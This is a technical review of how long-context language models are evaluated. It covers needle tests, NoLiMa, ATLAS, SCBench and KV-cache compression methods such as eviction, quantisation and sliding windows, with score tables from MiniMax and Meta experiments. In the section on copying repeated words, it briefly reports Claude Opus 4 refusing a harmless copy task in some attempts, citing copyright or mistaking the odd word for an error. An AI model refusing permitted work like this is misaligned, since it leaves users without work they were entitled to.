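The needle test's question shares much of its wording with the needle, so a model could find the answer by looking for a sentence containing "San Francisco" and "thing to do", with hardly any understanding of the text. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this shortcut. In a typical item, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. The two sentences share almost no words, so the model must know that the museum is in Helsinki.

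Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half as high as they did on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. When the researchers put shared wording back into the questions, accuracy on long texts rose substantially.

Hong and colleagues object that about 72% of the question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, so the test combines knowledge with search. That matters when comparing models, because one may know more about museums than another. It explains much less of a single model's drop in accuracy as the text gets longer, since GPT-4o answered nearly every question when the text was short. Hong and colleagues' own experiment supports this without relying on such facts. They wrote eight needles for each question, varying how closely the needle's meaning matched the question.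 Models generally did well with all eight in short texts, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar needles. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in Kamradt's early heatmap of GPT-4.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to improve the use of long input and reports baseline scores for two small open models without the modification. The table compares their NoLiMa scores with their scores on an easier question-answering task. The last column converts each fall to units of ability on the item-response curve, so that the losses can be compared on a common scale.

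| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Loss in units of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4% | 77.0% | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, question answering | 85.2% | 75.4% | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% | 2.4 |

If the tasks required the same ability and differed only in difficulty, each model would lose the same number of units on both. Qwen3-4B lost almost four times as many on NoLiMa. Either NoLiMa scores fall more steeply as ability declines, or matching by meaning deteriorates faster than the skills used in ordinary question answering. Qwen3-4B's NoLiMa score of 4.0% is also close to the floor, so NoLiMa is a poor test of further damage to small models.

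### Combining and following several facts

Some questions can only be answered by combining information from several passages. Hong and colleagues used 306 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark about past conversations between a user and an assistant. One question is how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, so the model has to find two dates and subtract them. Each question came in two versions, one with the full conversation history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and one with only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300.

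All the models did significantly better with the short version. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 responded that it could not calculate the number of days because the dates were missing, although the history included them. Models that reasoned at length before answering did better on both versions, but were still less accurate on the long one. Since the arithmetic was identical, the drop in accuracy must come from finding the facts in the longer text or from using them when there is so much other text.

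Other tasks require the model to follow a chain, where it needs each fact to know what to look for next. RULER's variable tracking is a minimal example. BABILong, another benchmark from 2024, scatters simple statements through the text of books. The model might read that John picked up the ball and later that he went to the garden. When asked where the ball is, it should answer that it is in the garden. HaystackCraft has questions of this kind in natural language, such as which continent contains the country that Luahoko belongs to. The model must first find out that Luahoko is in Tonga. Some questions require information from as many as four articles.

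OpenAI's GraphWalks makes the chains much denser. The input is a list of one-way links between nodes whose names are meaningless strings of characters. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. If a question asks which nodes are exactly two steps from A, the answer is D and E. Other questions ask for every node that leads directly to a given one. Scoring penalizes both missing nodes and wrong ones. The model can't tell from the text which links are important until it has worked out the previous step, so almost any line may matter.

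Hong and colleagues point out that longer GraphWalks inputs also contain larger graphs, so the problem gets harder as the text gets longer. A drop in score therefore can't be attributed to length alone. This matters less when comparing two versions of one model, because both get the same graph.

### Using the whole text, and writing at length

Oolong tests aggregation, which means drawing a conclusion from information spread across many parts of the input. A model might receive thousands of dated messages and have to decide whether complaints outnumbered thank-you notes in March. Each message is easy to classify, but a model that overlooks a tenth of them may get the total wrong. Even one miss could make an exact count wrong, though random omissions usually wouldn't change which of two very unequal totals is larger.

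RULER's word tasks have the same large scope as Oolong, but the model only has to recognise repeated words. In Oolong, it must also understand each item well enough to categorise it correctly. This brings Oolong closer to the combination of large scope and high dispersion that Goldman and colleagues found researchers had neglected.

All the tasks so far require fairly short answers. LongProc instead requires long, structured output, such as a table of details collected from a web page. A long answer gives the model many chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can lead to others because the model uses what it has already written to generate the rest.

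Hong and colleagues tested writing separately with a task that needs no reasoning. They gave models a sequence that repeated one word between 25 and 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in it, such as a single "apples" among many repetitions of "apple", and asked for an exact copy. Every model became less accurate as the sequence got longer, and models were most likely to place the different word correctly when it came near the beginning. Many models kept repeating the common word until they reached their output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes started producing unrelated text.

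Input and output grew together in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the models had trouble with reading or with writing. Some models also refused the task at times. Claude Opus 4 refused in 2.9% of attempts, in some cases because it took the odd word for an error or was concerned about copyright. The researchers excluded refusals from the scores, so the drop in scores reflects failed copies.

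### Recent models at up to a million tokens

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined several of these tasks into one benchmark and ran it on 26 models, using versions from May 2026 or earlier. They used MRCR with eight matching requests to measure retrieval, Oolong for aggregation and GraphWalks for reasoning. More practical tasks covered question answering, learning from examples in the prompt, understanding code and remembering long conversations. Most tasks came in eight lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens.

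Each ability has two scores, one averaged over lengths up to 128,000 tokens and one over lengths up to a million. Both averages are weighted by the number of tokens between one length and the next, so lengths up to 128,000 tokens make up about 12% of the longer average. Including them makes the decline look smaller than it is. GPT-5.2's retrieval score, for instance, fell from 88.2% to 47.3%, but between 128,000 and a million tokens it must have averaged about 42%.

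The table shows the combined average for MRCR, Oolong and GraphWalks in four leading models.

| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.5% | 56.6% |

The scores in the left-hand column lie within seven points of each other, and those in the right-hand column within 22. Length also hurt some abilities much more than others. GPT-5.2 lost 59% of its question-answering score when the range was extended, but still scored 98.0% on learning from examples. GLM-5 lost 81% on question answering and nothing on learning from examples. Retrieval and question answering were generally the most fragile, while code understanding declined little in most models.

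Part of the decline occurs because Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text longer than a model's context window, so the model never received that part. They acknowledge that sudden drops beyond 128,000 tokens can reflect this truncation as well as poor use of the input. Scores up to 128,000 tokens mostly avoid this problem, but they already vary widely. On MRCR, Kimi-K2.6 scored only 35.6% over that range.

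Models that write out their reasoning before they answer held up better. The overall score fell by less than 25% in 11 of these 15 models, and by 20% to 61% in the models that don't write out their reasoning. Writing out the reasoning may help because a model can note each fact as it finds it. But these models were also trained differently, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

### How well retrieval scores predict other work

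*HELMET* (2024) is a suite of long-context tasks that includes answering questions from retrieved passages and learning from labelled examples. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of its main result, scores on synthetic retrieval can correlate poorly with performance on such practical tasks, so a model that ranks high on a needle test may not rank high on them.

The weak correlation could mean that finding a fact has little to do with practical work. It could also come from the ceiling effect. The small differences between near-perfect scores are mostly chance, so the correlation would be weak even if finding facts were essential.

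ATLAS helps distinguish these explanations because its retrieval task, MRCR, is hard enough that models' scores differ. At lengths up to 128,000 tokens, models that ranked high on MRCR also tended to rank high on learning from examples, with a correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.70 for question answering and 0.69 for memory of conversations. So retrieval does correlate with these practical tasks when the test is hard enough to separate models, and the ceiling on needle scores probably accounts for part of their weak correlation with such tasks.

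Code was the exception, as its correlation with retrieval was 0.07. With only 26 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, but it is unlikely to be as high as for the other tasks. Qwen3.6-Plus ranked first on retrieval and 22nd on code. A developer choosing a model to work on a large codebase would learn little from even a demanding retrieval test.

Correlations across models are also weaker evidence about changes to a single model than they seem. Developers tend to improve many abilities at once, by using more data, more parameters and better training, so strong models are strong at most things. A compute-saving change, however, alters one part of one model. Even if retrieval and learning from examples rise together across all 26 models, one could fall without the other when a developer deletes half of a model's KV cache.

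## What do compute-saving changes remove, and why does one hidden fact survive?

The damage from a compute-saving change depends on which information the model can no longer use and on when developers make the change. If they build it in during training, the rest of the model can adapt, for instance by learning another way to carry information forward. If they apply it to a finished model, the model keeps computing as before, without adjusting for the missing information. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou (2025) acknowledge in *Expected Attention* that training-free methods like theirs perform worse than trained ones, but they take far fewer resources to adopt.

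Some changes also let the model skip a piece of information at one step and return to it at the next, whereas deleting a cache entry removes it permanently.

| Change | What the model loses | Usual timing | Can a later question still reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window layers | Direct access to older tokens in those layers | Training | Only through other layers |
| Linear attention | A separate record of each token | Training | Only if the fixed-size store still holds it |
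| Sparse attention | Links between some pairs of tokens | Either | Yes, if the cache is complete |
| Eviction | The deleted cache entries | Afterwards | No |
| Offloading | Entries not loaded at this step | Afterwards | Yes, if the selection finds them |
| Quantisation | Precision in every entry | Usually afterwards | Yes, at the lower precision |

### What each change takes away

Sliding-window attention limits a layer to the most recent tokens. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google's Gemma 3, in which five out of six layers reach back only 1,024 tokens. If all layers are the same size, this cuts the KV cache for 131,072 tokens to about 17% of what full attention would need. Tokens inside the window can still carry information from earlier ones, but it is mixed with everything else those tokens represent. The model therefore relies on the remaining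 full-attention layers to copy a distant sentence exactly.

Without full-attention layers, a model can fail even the needle test. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of the open model Mistral 7B, which used sliding-window attention, failed the test, while the second version, which used full attention, passed.

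Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a store of fixed size. In its simplest form, the model multiplies each number in a token's value v by each number in its key k, and adds the resulting grid to a running total S. To read from the store, it multiplies S by the query q:

S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

S q = (k₁·q) v₁ + (k₂·q) v₂ + … + (kₙ·q) vₙ

If the query q matches one key and is at right angles to all the others, the result is only the value stored with that key. But when each key is a list of 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, so in a longer text the values start to interfere. Related designs such as Mamba add gates that control how strongly the model writes new content and how fast old content fades. These gates can help the model preserve one odd sentence, but it still can't keep 131,072 tokens separate. Hybrid models such as Jamba therefore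 include some layers with full attention.

A model can use sparse attention while it reads the prompt or while it writes the answer. MInference, which works on already trained models, uses it only during reading and keeps the whole cache. Every token remains available, but the cached entries may hold less information. Suppose a clause late in a contract refers to "the fee above". If the model skipped attention from that clause to the fee, the clause's cached entries may not reflect the amount.

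During generation, Quest divides the cache into pages and chooses a few for each new token. It can skip a page for one token and choose it for the next. DeepSeek uses a trained version of sparse attention. A small "lightning indexer" scores the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to the highest-scoring ones.

Eviction deletes cache entries, so it requires predicting which ones the model will never need again. According to Devoto and colleagues, the ideal measure of an entry's importance is the attention weight it will receive multiplied by the size of its effect on the output. Because that weight depends on future queries, their method assumes these will follow roughly the same bell-shaped distribution as past ones. It then calculates the average score each key would get and deletes the entries with the lowest expected effect. An older method, StreamingLLM, keeps only the first few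 tokens and the most recent ones. Eviction is attractive despite the risk because it frees memory. Methods that keep the full cache and read it selectively do not reduce peak memory use, as Nawrot and colleagues note.

Offloading frees memory on the graphics processor without deleting anything. *ShadowKV* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) moves the values to the computer's main memory and keeps a compressed copy of the keys on the processor. It divides the text into groups of eight tokens and represents each group by the average of its keys. For each new token, it compares the query with these averages and fetches the best-matching groups. With 131,072 tokens, it might fetch 256 groups, or 1.56% of the text.

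Averaging over a group of eight tokens can hide a single relevant one. If that token scores 16 units above the other seven, it raises the group's score by only 2. Sun and colleagues found that neighbouring keys are usually similar, which makes this less of a problem, and they keep the most irregular groups, about 0.3% of the total, permanently on the processor. This may work well for needles, because they are deliberately unlike the surrounding text.

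Quantisation keeps every token but stores it less precisely. KIVI, a widely used method, reduces each number from 16 bits to 2, so each number can take only four values within its range. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would shrink a full 16 GiB cache to a little over 2 GiB. All the keys are then slightly wrong, and so are the scores that determine where the model attends.

### Why the needle gets through

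Kamradt's needle is about 25 tokens long. A method that keeps one cache entry in 32 can store 4,096 tokens from a 131,072-token text, so it can discard almost everything and still keep the whole needle.

Finding a needle also concentrates attention on a few tokens. If a head puts 98% of its weight on the needle, loading the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens captures at least 98% of the weight. If a task leads the head to spread its weight evenly over the whole text, the same number of tokens captures only 1.6%. As Mohtashami and Jaggi argued, only a limited number of keys can have a large weight, but many small weights can add up to most of the total.

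The method also has to keep the right tokens, which is easier when the needle is unlike its surroundings. *SCBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the filler in needle tests is repetitive and therefore easy to compress. It contrasts these tests with a list of 2,500 random key-value pairs, from which the model must return the value for one key. The answer is again a single fact, but before the question arrives, nothing distinguishes that pair from the other 2,499. A method that keeps one entry in 32 could preserve at most about 78 complete pairs, so it has at most about a 3% chance of keeping the right one.

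Another reason is that only a few attention heads do the copying. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 needle tests on each of several models. Whenever a model wrote a word from the needle, they checked which heads gave most of their attention to that word in the text. They called a head a retrieval head if it did this for at least 10% of the needle's tokens on average. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, and roughly half to three quarters never did it.

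Wu and colleagues then switched off heads in a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, which has 1,024 of them. The needle score was 63.6% without the top 20 retrieval heads and 94.7% without 20 other heads chosen at random. They suggested that developers could save memory by trimming the cache of every head except the retrieval heads. DuoAttention, a later method, learns separately for each head what to keep in its cache.

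This is a sensible way to save memory, but it makes the needle test a poor check on the result. Researchers identify the heads by running needle tests, so a method that spares those heads protects the very skill that the test measures. Wu and colleagues' own results on Mistral 7B suggest how much the other heads matter:

| Heads switched off | Finding answers in news articles | School mathematics, with written reasoning |
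|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 45.1 |
| 100 random heads | 55.4 | 21.3 |
| 100 retrieval heads | 32.3 | 2.0 |

Switching off 100 random heads had almost no effect on finding answers but more than halved the mathematics score. These results don't predict how much trimming a cache would hurt performance, because the mathematics problems are short and switching off a head does more harm than deleting some of its older cache entries. But they show that a model can lose a lot of its capability and still extract facts well.

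The needle test may not even identify the best heads for retrieval. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues found a better set by measuring attention on questions from real tasks. Researchers still start from the needle test, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026).

### When the next question is different

In most needle tests, the question comes at the end of the prompt. A method that compresses the cache after reading the prompt can therefore use the question to select what to keep. SnapKV, an eviction method, does this by keeping the entries that received the most attention from the last part of the prompt. The needle survives because the question's tokens attend strongly to it.

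A service often stores the cache for a long document and reuses it for many questions. SCBench tests this situation with 931 sessions, each with one text and an average of about five questions. In its "multi-turn" mode, the questions form one conversation. In its "multi-request" mode, they arrive separately, and a method has to process the text without access to the questions. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in the multi-request mode. The whole-text tasks include summarising, finding the median of a long list of numbers and learning from many examples.

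| Method | Target size | Exact retrieval | Retrieval by meaning | Whole-text tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 43.6 |
| MInference (sparse reading, full cache) | 1/32 | 28.9 | 35.6 | 50.1 |
| RetrievalAttention (selective loading) | 1/32 | 17.9 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Quest (selective loading) | 1/32 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 31.8 |
| KIVI (quantisation) | 1/8 | 7.6 | 30.1 | 33.1 |
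| SnapKV (eviction) | 1/32 | 0.3 | 14.2 | 35.7 |

SnapKV lost nearly all of its ability to retrieve one exact random string among thousands, but kept about four fifths of its score on whole-text tasks. Needle tests therefore don't establish that retrieval is more robust than other abilities. The whole-text tasks may have held up better because summaries and examples contain a lot of redundancy.

Keeping the full cache helped, but it didn't ensure exact retrieval. Quest can return to any page, yet it scored only 6.7 on that task, because an entry is useful only if the method selects it. The table doesn't rank the families fairly, because KIVI compressed the cache much less than the others and most methods would do better at milder settings.

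Li and colleagues tested SnapKV with and without letting it see the question. Without the question, its score on retrieval by meaning fell from 19.0 to 9.7. Their analysis of attention on the key-value task found that the important entries stayed much the same while the model answered one question but changed substantially for the next. A small cache chosen for the first question is therefore likely to lack entries needed for the second. Across SCBench, methods with a small, fixed-size cache did well only on the first request.

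A needle can survive cache compression even when the method runs without access to the question. Devoto and colleagues withheld the question during compression to avoid favouring methods like SnapKV, and Qwen3-8B still matched its baseline on the needle test with half of its cache removed. The remaining half has room for the needle and a great deal of filler.

### How much blurring a needle can absorb

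A needle that stays in the cache may still be harder to find, because quantisation or a poorer cache can lower its attention score. A simple calculation shows how far the score can fall before the model notices a difference. Imagine a single attention head and a needle that consists of one token. The needle scores m units higher than each of n other tokens, which all have the same score. The attention formula then gives

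weight of the needle = eᵐ / (eᵐ + n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − ln n)))

The second form is the item-response curve again, with the needle's lead m in place of ability and ln n in place of difficulty. For 131,072 tokens, ln n is about 11.8. Doubling the length of the text adds only 0.7, so a large lead can offset a large increase in length.

The table shows what happens as damage reduces the lead. In the last column, the text also contains ten decoys that score 13 units above the filler, and the damage affects only the needle.

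| Needle's lead over the filler (m) | Needle's weight, filler only | Needle's weight, with ten decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.5% | 66% |
| 15 | 96% | 42% |
| 14 | 90% | 21% |
| 13 | 77% | 9% |
| 12 | 55% | 3% |

The first two units of damage reduce the needle's weight by about 8 percentage points among plain filler and 45 among decoys. With filler only, most of the drop comes later, as the lead approaches 11.8. Decoys can also lower the needle's weight in an undamaged model. If they score one unit below a needle with a lead of 16, the needle's weight is only about 21%.

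The contrast depends on the damage affecting the needle more than the decoys. If quantisation lowered all eleven scores by the same amount, the balance between the needle and the decoys would not change, and the harder task would reveal little more than the easier one. Random errors would have an intermediate effect, sometimes helping the needle and sometimes a decoy.

Deleting filler can even increase the needle's weight. With a lead of 12, removing half of the other tokens raises it from 55% to 71%. An eviction method could therefore improve a needle score slightly while destroying information that other questions need.

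This is a simplified model. Real needles have many tokens, real models combine many heads over many layers, and filler tokens do not all score the same. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) let the other tokens' scores vary, drawing them at random from a normal distribution. The highest of 131,072 such scores is typically more than four standard deviations above the average, so a long text can produce strong competitors by chance. They proved that retrieval stays accurate only if the needle's lead grows at least as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of competitors. That growth is slow, so a model could still find a conspicuous needle in a very long text.

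### What measured attention shows

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured such leads in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The passage containing the answer scored 7 to 10 units above repetitive filler, but only 2 to 3 above Wikipedia passages on a related topic. These leads are averages over whole passages, so they can't be used as m in the formula, where a single token has the whole lead. On average, the related passages scored 5.8 units above the filler, so one token from a related passage received as much attention as about 340 tokens of filler.

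A few related passages should therefore cause most of the loss in accuracy. On one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, replacing the first 10% of the filler with such passages caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss. Gao and colleagues divided all of Llama's attention scores by 0.9, which widens the gaps between scores and, on this account, should favour the correct passage, but accuracy fell. They suggest that the rest of the model had learned to work with the original scores. That would also be a reason to expect problems when developers change attention in a trained model.

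*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared attention with accuracy on individual questions in five small open models. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 100% of the time at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. When Liu replaced the filler with similar sentences about secret codes, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%.

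Attention changed as the formula would suggest. In tests of up to 2,048 tokens, the heads that attended most to the correct sentence gave it 51% to 77% of their weight when it stood alone and 17% to 31% when it was among the similar sentences, depending on the model. The weight on the correct sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the models lost, while text length explained 2% to 8%.

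The steep fall in accuracy is hard to interpret, however, because some of the added sentences gave the river a different code and the text didn't show which code was correct. Liu drew the subject of each sentence at random from 51 nouns, so the river sometimes came up again. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rival codes on average, and even a perfect reader could only have guessed. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens with no rival code, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, so sentences about other nouns did little harm. The decoys in the margin calculation, which score almost as high as the needle, are therefore closer to the contradictory sentences than to ordinary distractors. Liu could not test ordinary distractors alone in longer texts, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more happened to contain a contradiction.

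Liu also found that errors do not appear as soon as attention falls. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight on the correct sentence had fallen to about 35%, and then rose steeply. In the formula, a needle's lead can shrink considerably before its weight falls much, and Liu's result shows that the weight can then fall considerably before the answer changes. A lead of 16 would have to drop to about 11.2 before the weight reached 35%. That figure is only a rough illustration, because Liu averaged the weight over eight heads and the threshold differed between models. Liu did not intervene on attention, so the experiment shows that low attention predicts errors but not that it causes them.

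One of Liu's results goes against the formula. Liu hid the neutral filler from Qwen2.5-1.5B while leaving the remaining tokens at their original positions. Accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell from 96–99% to 48–54%, even though the correct sentence had fewer competitors and should have been easier to find. Liu attributes the drop to long gaps between positions that were absent from the model's training. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost much less accuracy. Eviction can leave gaps too, although it usually happens after the model has processed the whole text and leaves more tokens in place. If a method deletes enough of the filler, a model may fail the needle test even though the needle is still in the cache.

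## What did easy tests miss when attention was redesigned in training?

When a model has adapted to a more efficient form of attention during training, scores equal to those of full attention are more credible than they would be if its cache had been halved after training, but they can still mislead. MiniMax and Meta each compared such a design with full attention in closely matched models, and both designs tied with full attention on easier tasks but did worse on harder ones. Models with a fixed-size memory, by contrast, often fail even the plain needle test.

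### MiniMax's first hybrid

MiniMax built its model Text-01 by alternating layers of full attention and Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention. During development, it relied on four standard benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), BBH (reasoning puzzles), MATH (competition problems) and LongBench (questions, summaries and code based on longer documents). In a post explaining why it later changed course, MiniMax (2025) recalled that the hybrid had looked just as good as full attention on these benchmarks, and that it had confirmed this with its own small-scale models. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning, in which each step depends on a fact found in the previous one.

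MiniMax then developed proxy metrics for this weakness and revised the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. The company still did not trust the result, because it had not checked whether the proxies tracked real performance at larger scale or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Its later M2 series uses full attention in every layer. The technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), calls the link between such proxies and real performance fragile.

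Neither document gives scores for the multi-hop deficits or names the tasks that exposed them, so the size of the loss is unknown. The cause of the earlier tie is also uncertain. MiniMax described all four benchmarks as saturated by October 2025, but its own models may not have been near the ceiling when it compared them a year earlier. The models may have tied on MMLU, BBH and MATH simply because these benchmarks use short inputs, which hardly test the use of distant text.

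It is also unclear why the deficit appeared only at a larger scale. The hybrid may lose more as models grow, or small models may do so badly at multi-hop reasoning with any kind of attention that the hybrid had no room to do worse. The second explanation would be a floor effect, which is especially likely in small trial runs.

MiniMax returned to full attention partly for reasons other than quality. It said that software for linear attention was immature, that the method was more sensitive to low-precision numbers, and that developers still had to make it work with common ways of speeding up a model. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of capacity loss than the measurements MiniMax later published for a different hybrid.

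### The sliding-window version of M2

That hybrid combined full attention with sliding-window attention. MiniMax took a model that had already learned with full attention and continued its training with the new pattern, using hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried different proportions of the two kinds of attention, mixed them both between and within layers, and adjusted how the model represents position. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that every variant got worse at retrieval, multi-hop reasoning and learning from examples. It gives these scores for one hybrid at M2's full size, before any training on instructions:

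| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Multi-query retrieval, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Common-word extraction, 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Multi-query retrieval, 128,000 tokens | 99 | 93 |
| Common-word extraction, 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Learning from examples (HELMET) | 75.8 | 72.7 |
| Translation from Kalamang | 60.0 | 45.0 |
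| Translation into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has very few speakers, so a model has to learn it from reference material in the prompt. Both translation scores measure similarity to a human translation, but on different scales, so they are comparable only across a row. The hybrid's losses here are large, and translation is much closer to real work than counting words is.

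The ceiling effect can't explain the tie on MATH. A score of 60.3% is on the steep part of the item-response curve, where losing one unit of ability would lower it to about 36%. More likely, the scores tied because MATH problems don't need distant text. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, by Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), shows how little of the input some short benchmarks require. When each token could attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent, existing models kept 99.0% of their average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks. But with the same restriction, Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics with written working fell from 50.8% to 2.7%.

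The ties at 32,000 tokens are harder to interpret because scores of 99% leave little room for a difference to show. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid made about seven times as many errors as the baseline on multi-query retrieval and nearly three times as many on common-word extraction. Those are losses of about 2.0 and 1.3 units of ability, although RULER's partial credit makes the conversion approximate. Losses that large at 32,000 tokens would have given the hybrid scores of about 93% and 97% instead of 99%, so the ties are evidence against them.

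The RULER scores don't rule out a smaller loss. All of those in the report are whole numbers, which suggests they were rounded. True scores of 99.4% and 98.6% would both appear as 99, although the second model would be making more than twice as many errors. That difference is about 0.9 units of ability, enough to lower a score of 75% on a harder task to 56%. To find out whether the hybrid had lost any ability at 32,000 tokens, MiniMax would have needed a task at that length on which the baseline made more mistakes.

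In the comparison at 128,000 tokens, multi-query retrieval also revealed the loss, even though the baseline scored 99%. The hybrid's score dropped by fewer points on this task than on common-word extraction, but the loss was larger when measured in units of ability. A test with a ceiling can therefore still reveal damage if the damage is severe enough. MiniMax did not publish a single-needle score for either version.

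### Results after further training

MiniMax then trained both versions on examples of good answers and compared them on agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a task over many steps. The results were mixed.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | Working in a command line | 26.7 | 23.8 |
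| BrowseComp-zh | Searching the Chinese web | 32.8 | 28.7 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 53.4 | 51.5 |
| τ²-Bench telecom | Customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail | Customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | Web research | 58.0 | 63.0 |

The hybrid did worse on five of the seven and better on two. It also did better on IFBench, a test of following instructions (27.2 against 23.1), and worse on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond (72.7 against 75.3). Both versions scored 86.7 on a mathematics competition.

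According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the hybrid did significantly worse on benchmarks with more than 32,000 tokens of context, while differences on shorter ones were small and mixed. That fits the results before this training, but the agent scores alone are weak evidence for this pattern. The report gives no margins of error, but for a benchmark with 100 tasks, about the size of some of the agent benchmarks, the gap between two scores in this range has a standard error of about six or seven points. Only the telecom gap seems unlikely to be due to chance, and the hybrid's two wins may be luck too. The translation results and the word-extraction results at 128,000 tokens are more convincing.

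The experiment also doesn't show how well sliding windows work in a model trained with them from the start. In MiniMax's analysis, the heads that retrieve and copy distant text form early in pre-training, and later training can barely change them. A developer could let those heads keep full attention, but MiniMax thought it nearly impossible to identify them all. The company called the work an early, failed attempt and suggested that readers look at models such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, especially their long-context performance.

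### Meta's self-pruned cache

In *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention*, Szilvasy, Faysse and colleagues at Meta (2026) let the model learn which key-value pairs to store. They added a small network that uses the model's internal representation of each token to give each of the token's key-value pairs a usefulness score u between 0 and 1. The 128 most recent tokens always stay available. Older pairs stay in the cache only if their score reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

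A hard threshold would make it difficult for the network to learn, because a tiny change in u usually has no effect. For most of the training, the researchers therefore used u to reduce a token's attention weight gradually. For tokens outside the recent window, the weight before normalisation becomes

uᵢ × exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

Each token has a score, u. When u is 1, attention to the token works as usual, and when u is close to 0, the token is almost ignored. All the scores start near 1. The model is trained only to predict the next token, with no reward for saving memory, but it still lowers most of the scores toward 0. In the last quarter of this training stage, the researchers froze the scoring network and gradually replaced the partial weights with yes-or-no decisions so that the model could adjust to the real threshold.

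This joint training affects how much of the cache is kept. When Szilvasy and colleagues froze a smaller language model and trained only the scoring network, the network kept more than 80% of the cache.

The comparison is unusually fair because both 8.1-billion-parameter models started from the same full-attention checkpoint and received the same further training, one with full attention and the other with self-pruning. The full-attention model averaged 54.8% on 16 short benchmarks, and the self-pruned model averaged 54.6%. Both scored 100% at every length up to 32,000 tokens on the simplest RULER needle task, which hides a number in repetitive filler. At 32,000 tokens, the self-pruned model kept only 5.2% of the cache entries outside the recent window.

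Scores fell on the harder retrieval tasks at 32,000 tokens. Multi-query retrieval dropped from 76.3% to 65.6%, a gap of at least 3.7 standard errors with 500 examples per task. This is a loss of about half a unit of ability, which would be invisible on the simplest needle task. If the baseline missed one needle in 1,000, the same loss would raise the error rate to only 1.7 in 1,000.

However, the standard error accounts only for the choice of questions. Two models can also differ because of chance variation in training, and each version was trained only once. At 16,000 tokens, the self-pruned model scored 89.1% on multi-value retrieval and the baseline 77.6%, a difference as large as the multi-query loss but in the opposite direction. The loss at 32,000 tokens is more credible because six of the eight retrieval tasks got worse there, compared with two at 16,000. Szilvasy and colleagues suggest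 that this loss occurred because the model was trained on too little text of the maximum length.

### What happened when the models practised the test

Szilvasy and colleagues then repeated the comparison with RULER-style text making up about 1.7% of the training data. This text covered all the tasks except question answering. The table shows scores at 32,000 tokens for both experiments.

| RULER tasks | No practice: full attention | No practice: self-pruned | Practice: full attention | Practice: self-pruned |
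|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight retrieval tasks | 76.6% | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Variable tracking | 88.5% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 99.0% |
| Common-word extraction | 0.9% | 0.6% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| Frequent-word extraction | 61.0% | 65.6% | 97.6% | 94.2% |
| Two question-answering tasks | 30.9% | 30.3% | 29.9% | 33.2% |
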